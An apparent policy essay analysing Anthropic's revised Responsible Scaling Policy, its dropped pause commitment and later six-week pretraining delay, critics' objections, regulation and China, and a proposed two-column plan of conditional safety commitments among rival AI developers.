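Anthropic used the competition argument to justify the best-known retreat from a safety commitment. In September 2023 it had published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and 11 other companies later adopted similar ones. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. It required Anthropic to pause development and release if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

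Williams and Freund, writing for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's promise always had an escape clause. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, in which case Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate.

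Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the pause commitment when it took effect on 24 February. It attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. If one developer paused and the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". The policy says this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

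Williams and Freund summarise further reasons from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it. In addition, no one could yet meet some of the strictest security standards.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and now promises to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It also promised to publish two new documents: a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals that are "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months, which assesses the overall danger of the company's models and explains why it is continuing. Anthropic moved stronger safeguards for future models, which it says it can't commit to alone, into a separate list of recommendations for the whole industry.

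An appendix sets out when competitors' positions would change what Anthropic does. A "highly capable" model here means, roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress.

| If Anthropic has clear or strong evidence that | It promises to |
|---|---|
| It has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead" |
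| Every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The policy does not say how many weeks count as a significant lead, and Anthropic judges for itself whether it has one. Anthropic also acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. The promises to delay apply only when there is clear or strong evidence, so Anthropic is more likely to continue than to delay when it is unsure.

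Williams and Freund point out that this reverses the starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead. The starting point can decide the outcome of an assurance game. If two companies each accept unless the other refuses, both will accept. But if each refuses until the other accepts, they can go on refusing indefinitely, even though both would gain from acceptance.

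### The six-week delay

Anthropic softened the wording in April 2026, adding that it may pause in other situations too. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, says the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He denies that any incident prompted it.

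Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This is weak evidence that a delay costs little, since share prices move for many reasons and investors can't yet know how many customers will leave. News reports also differed on what had stopped. Lotz (2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*) describes a delay to training, while Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference affects the cost, because a release pause loses sales at once and a training delay loses them months later, if at all.

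The delay shows that a leading developer can act alone for six weeks when its managers want to. But Anthropic had not promised to delay, so a new chief executive could decide differently next time without breaking a commitment.

### An alternative plan without prices

Anthropic's industry recommendations closely resemble an alternative safety plan. The policy lists them in a table beside what the company intends to do, so a reader can compare the alternative with something close to a baseline. Each row also has a trigger. For example, if AI can automate the work of large research teams, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a hostile state could not steal and misuse its model. Anthropic's own plan for that row includes ambitious security research and detailed logs of its AI development, but it does not guarantee that the company will reach the recommended level.

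The recommendations in Anthropic's policy have no cost estimates, deadlines or responsible managers. Without cost estimates, nobody outside Anthropic can judge its claim that some of them are too expensive to adopt alone. Protection against the best-resourced state attackers might cost it 1% of revenue or 20%, and its argument for not acting alone would be far stronger at 20%. The policy also sets no date by which another company, or Anthropic's next chief executive, must respond.

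An outside author could start from this table, add the missing parts and send it to every developer that Anthropic thinks should follow it. Williams and Freund suggest some less demanding commitments that Anthropic could have made unconditionally, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to the roadmap's goals, or requiring board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither would give a rival much of an advantage.

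### What the critics say

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised and published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and calls it "not a safe AI company". It had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*.

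Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the three charges in the nonprofit's accompanying announcement: that Anthropic presents self-improvement to the public as a danger and to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. If the last charge is right, it damages Anthropic's defence most, because a company that can't act safely unless its rivals do too should want a law that binds them.

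The statement accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The word "quietly" is open to dispute, because Anthropic published a long explanation of the February revision. Such an explanation can still leave changes out, as Zhu found across several developers' revisions.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, makes a different criticism. She says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing, and that its policies always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on present harms. Restoring the pause commitment would not be enough for her.

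Williams and Freund also disliked the revision at first. They thought a pause would have been a credible warning that might have pushed governments to act, and feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse. In *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Center for AI Safety describes the same danger as a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development and so encourage further loosening.

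Williams and Freund came to hold a more favourable view. They had never thought a pause likely. They compare three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last because an honest policy is better than a promise the company won't keep. But a company could also promise a limited pause, for example of six weeks. Anthropic has since paused for that long, so there were more than three options in February.

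Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires. That fits the dispute fairly well, because the defenders mostly compare Anthropic with its rivals, while the critics compare it with what safety would take. Better evidence about the rivals would therefore not settle the dispute.

The statement's signatories don't agree on a remedy either. They include Nate Soares, who wants to shut AI development down, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. They could agree on a criticism but probably not on a list of measures. The statement therefore contains no specific measures that Anthropic could accept or reject one by one.

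### Law, prototypes and China

Amodei now argues that companies can't solve this problem alone. His November essay calls for laws to slow the most advanced AI development, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026) reports that he wants the US government to be able to halt such work temporarily.

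In the two-company prisoner's dilemma, refusing is worth $235 million more than accepting, whatever the other company does. A law that fined refusal by more than that amount would make accepting the better choice for both. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be too small to change either company's choice.

People who favour voluntary plans need not disagree, because they can see the plans as drafts of a later law. Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary action is not enough but makes effective regulation easier. There is decent evidence for this. Williams and Freund credit safety frameworks with providing a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) recommends that Chinese regulators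 require such frameworks too.

A company that drafts its own law has a conflict of interest. In October 2026 somebody leaked a federal bill that Anthropic had written. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, called the bill a translation of the company's published ideas in a reply that appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz objects that the bill would have overridden so much state law that passing nothing might have been as good. Cimino said the draft left out Amodei's ideas on slowing development partly because they were too new to put into policy language. A plan whose items already have triggers, deadlines and costs would be easier to put into policy language, and an outside author would have less reason to weaken it.

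Others fear that regulation would give China the lead. American law can't stop a Chinese company from training a model, and if American companies slow down for long enough, a Chinese one will overtake them. The United States would then have given up its influence over how the technology develops without having made it safe. This worry is serious because Amodei himself puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. This is why Plan A depends on an agreement between the two countries.

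This argument is stronger the longer the delay. A week of extra testing would use up hardly any of that lead, six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it, and a two-year pause would use up all of it. The argument is therefore strong against a long American pause but weak against most items in an alternative safety plan.

Since August 2023, China has also required companies to register many public-facing generative AI services and pass a security assessment before release. Seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security, with less on preventing catastrophes. So an American company could not assume that a Chinese rival was taking equivalent measures.

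### Plans with two columns

A company that fears acting alone can say what it would do if others joined. An alternative safety plan could therefore give each line two entries, one for what the company would do alone and one for what it would do if named rivals did the same. Here is the invented plan in that form.

| Measure | Alone | If both named rivals do the same | How to verify the rivals' part |
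|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for safety | 2% for six months ($100m) | 5% for six months ($250m) | An auditor checks all three companies' chip logs every month, using one definition of safety work |
| Delay for outside testing | None | Four weeks ($150m) | Each company gives the costing body its planned release date six months ahead |
| Extra safety staff | 40 for a year ($40m) | 40 for a year ($40m) | Not needed, because the entries are the same |
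| **Total** | **$140m** | **$440m** | |

The delay is the hardest measure to verify. A company could add a month to its planned date, then remove it later and call that a delay. A company that cheats on a delay also benefits quickly, since four weeks may pass before anyone notices. A continuing measure, such as the share of computing power, is safer to match because a company that catches a rival cheating in the first month can cut its own share in the second. The company should then fall back to the "alone" column, so that one rival's cheating doesn't cancel the whole plan.

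Naming the rivals avoids a weakness in Anthropic's appendix, where one promise depends on *all* relevant competitors having strong safety measures, so a single careless company can keep the condition from ever being met. A condition that covers fewer companies is easier to meet, but a company left off the list can still take customers. The author should probably name the two or three rivals that would gain most from the delay.

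The condition about a lead could also include a number. For example, a company might delay for up to half of its lead over the next developer, as estimated by an outside evaluator. With a 12-week lead, it would delay for at most six weeks and still be ahead. Public test scores would not be enough to measure the lead, because the strongest models may be unreleased. The evaluator would need access to several developers at once and would have to keep each one's secrets from the others.

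Each company could leave a signed acceptance with the costing body, to take effect once all the companies have signed, so that none has to wait for the others. If the agreement is enforceable, it can work even when the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, since each gains more from joint acceptance than from joint refusal. But competitors who agree to delay their products may break antitrust law, so they would need legal advice and perhaps a government exemption.

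### Whether a duty to answer avoids the problem

A duty to answer costs far less than a duty to pause, and too little to make any company fall behind its competitors. At the invented plan's rate of $1 million a year for each employee, the 160 working days needed to answer four plans a year would cost roughly $0.7 million, about one six-hundredth of the $440 million plan.

Answering can still have other disadvantages that rivals avoid, such as the legal and commercial risks of putting reasons in writing. The company that answers may also attract more criticism than one that stays silent, which is a good reason to send the same plan to every large developer and list those that don't reply.

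Anthropic's policy already contains a limited duty of this kind. If the company judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and it justifies its decision to continue partly by what others are doing, it must compare its safeguards with its competitors' in its Risk Report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument is a major reason for the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Anthropic evidently thinks it can explain its decisions in this way even while its competitors do not.

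A company could still reject all 20 lines because "our competitors don't do this", and it might be right each time. It should then have to name those competitors and fill in the second column with what it would do if they acted too. If three developers would each refuse a four-week delay alone but accept it together, a regulator or the costing body could learn the terms of a possible agreement from their answers. If a company would refuse a measure even if all the rivals it named adopted it, competition with them can't be its reason, and it has to give another one.
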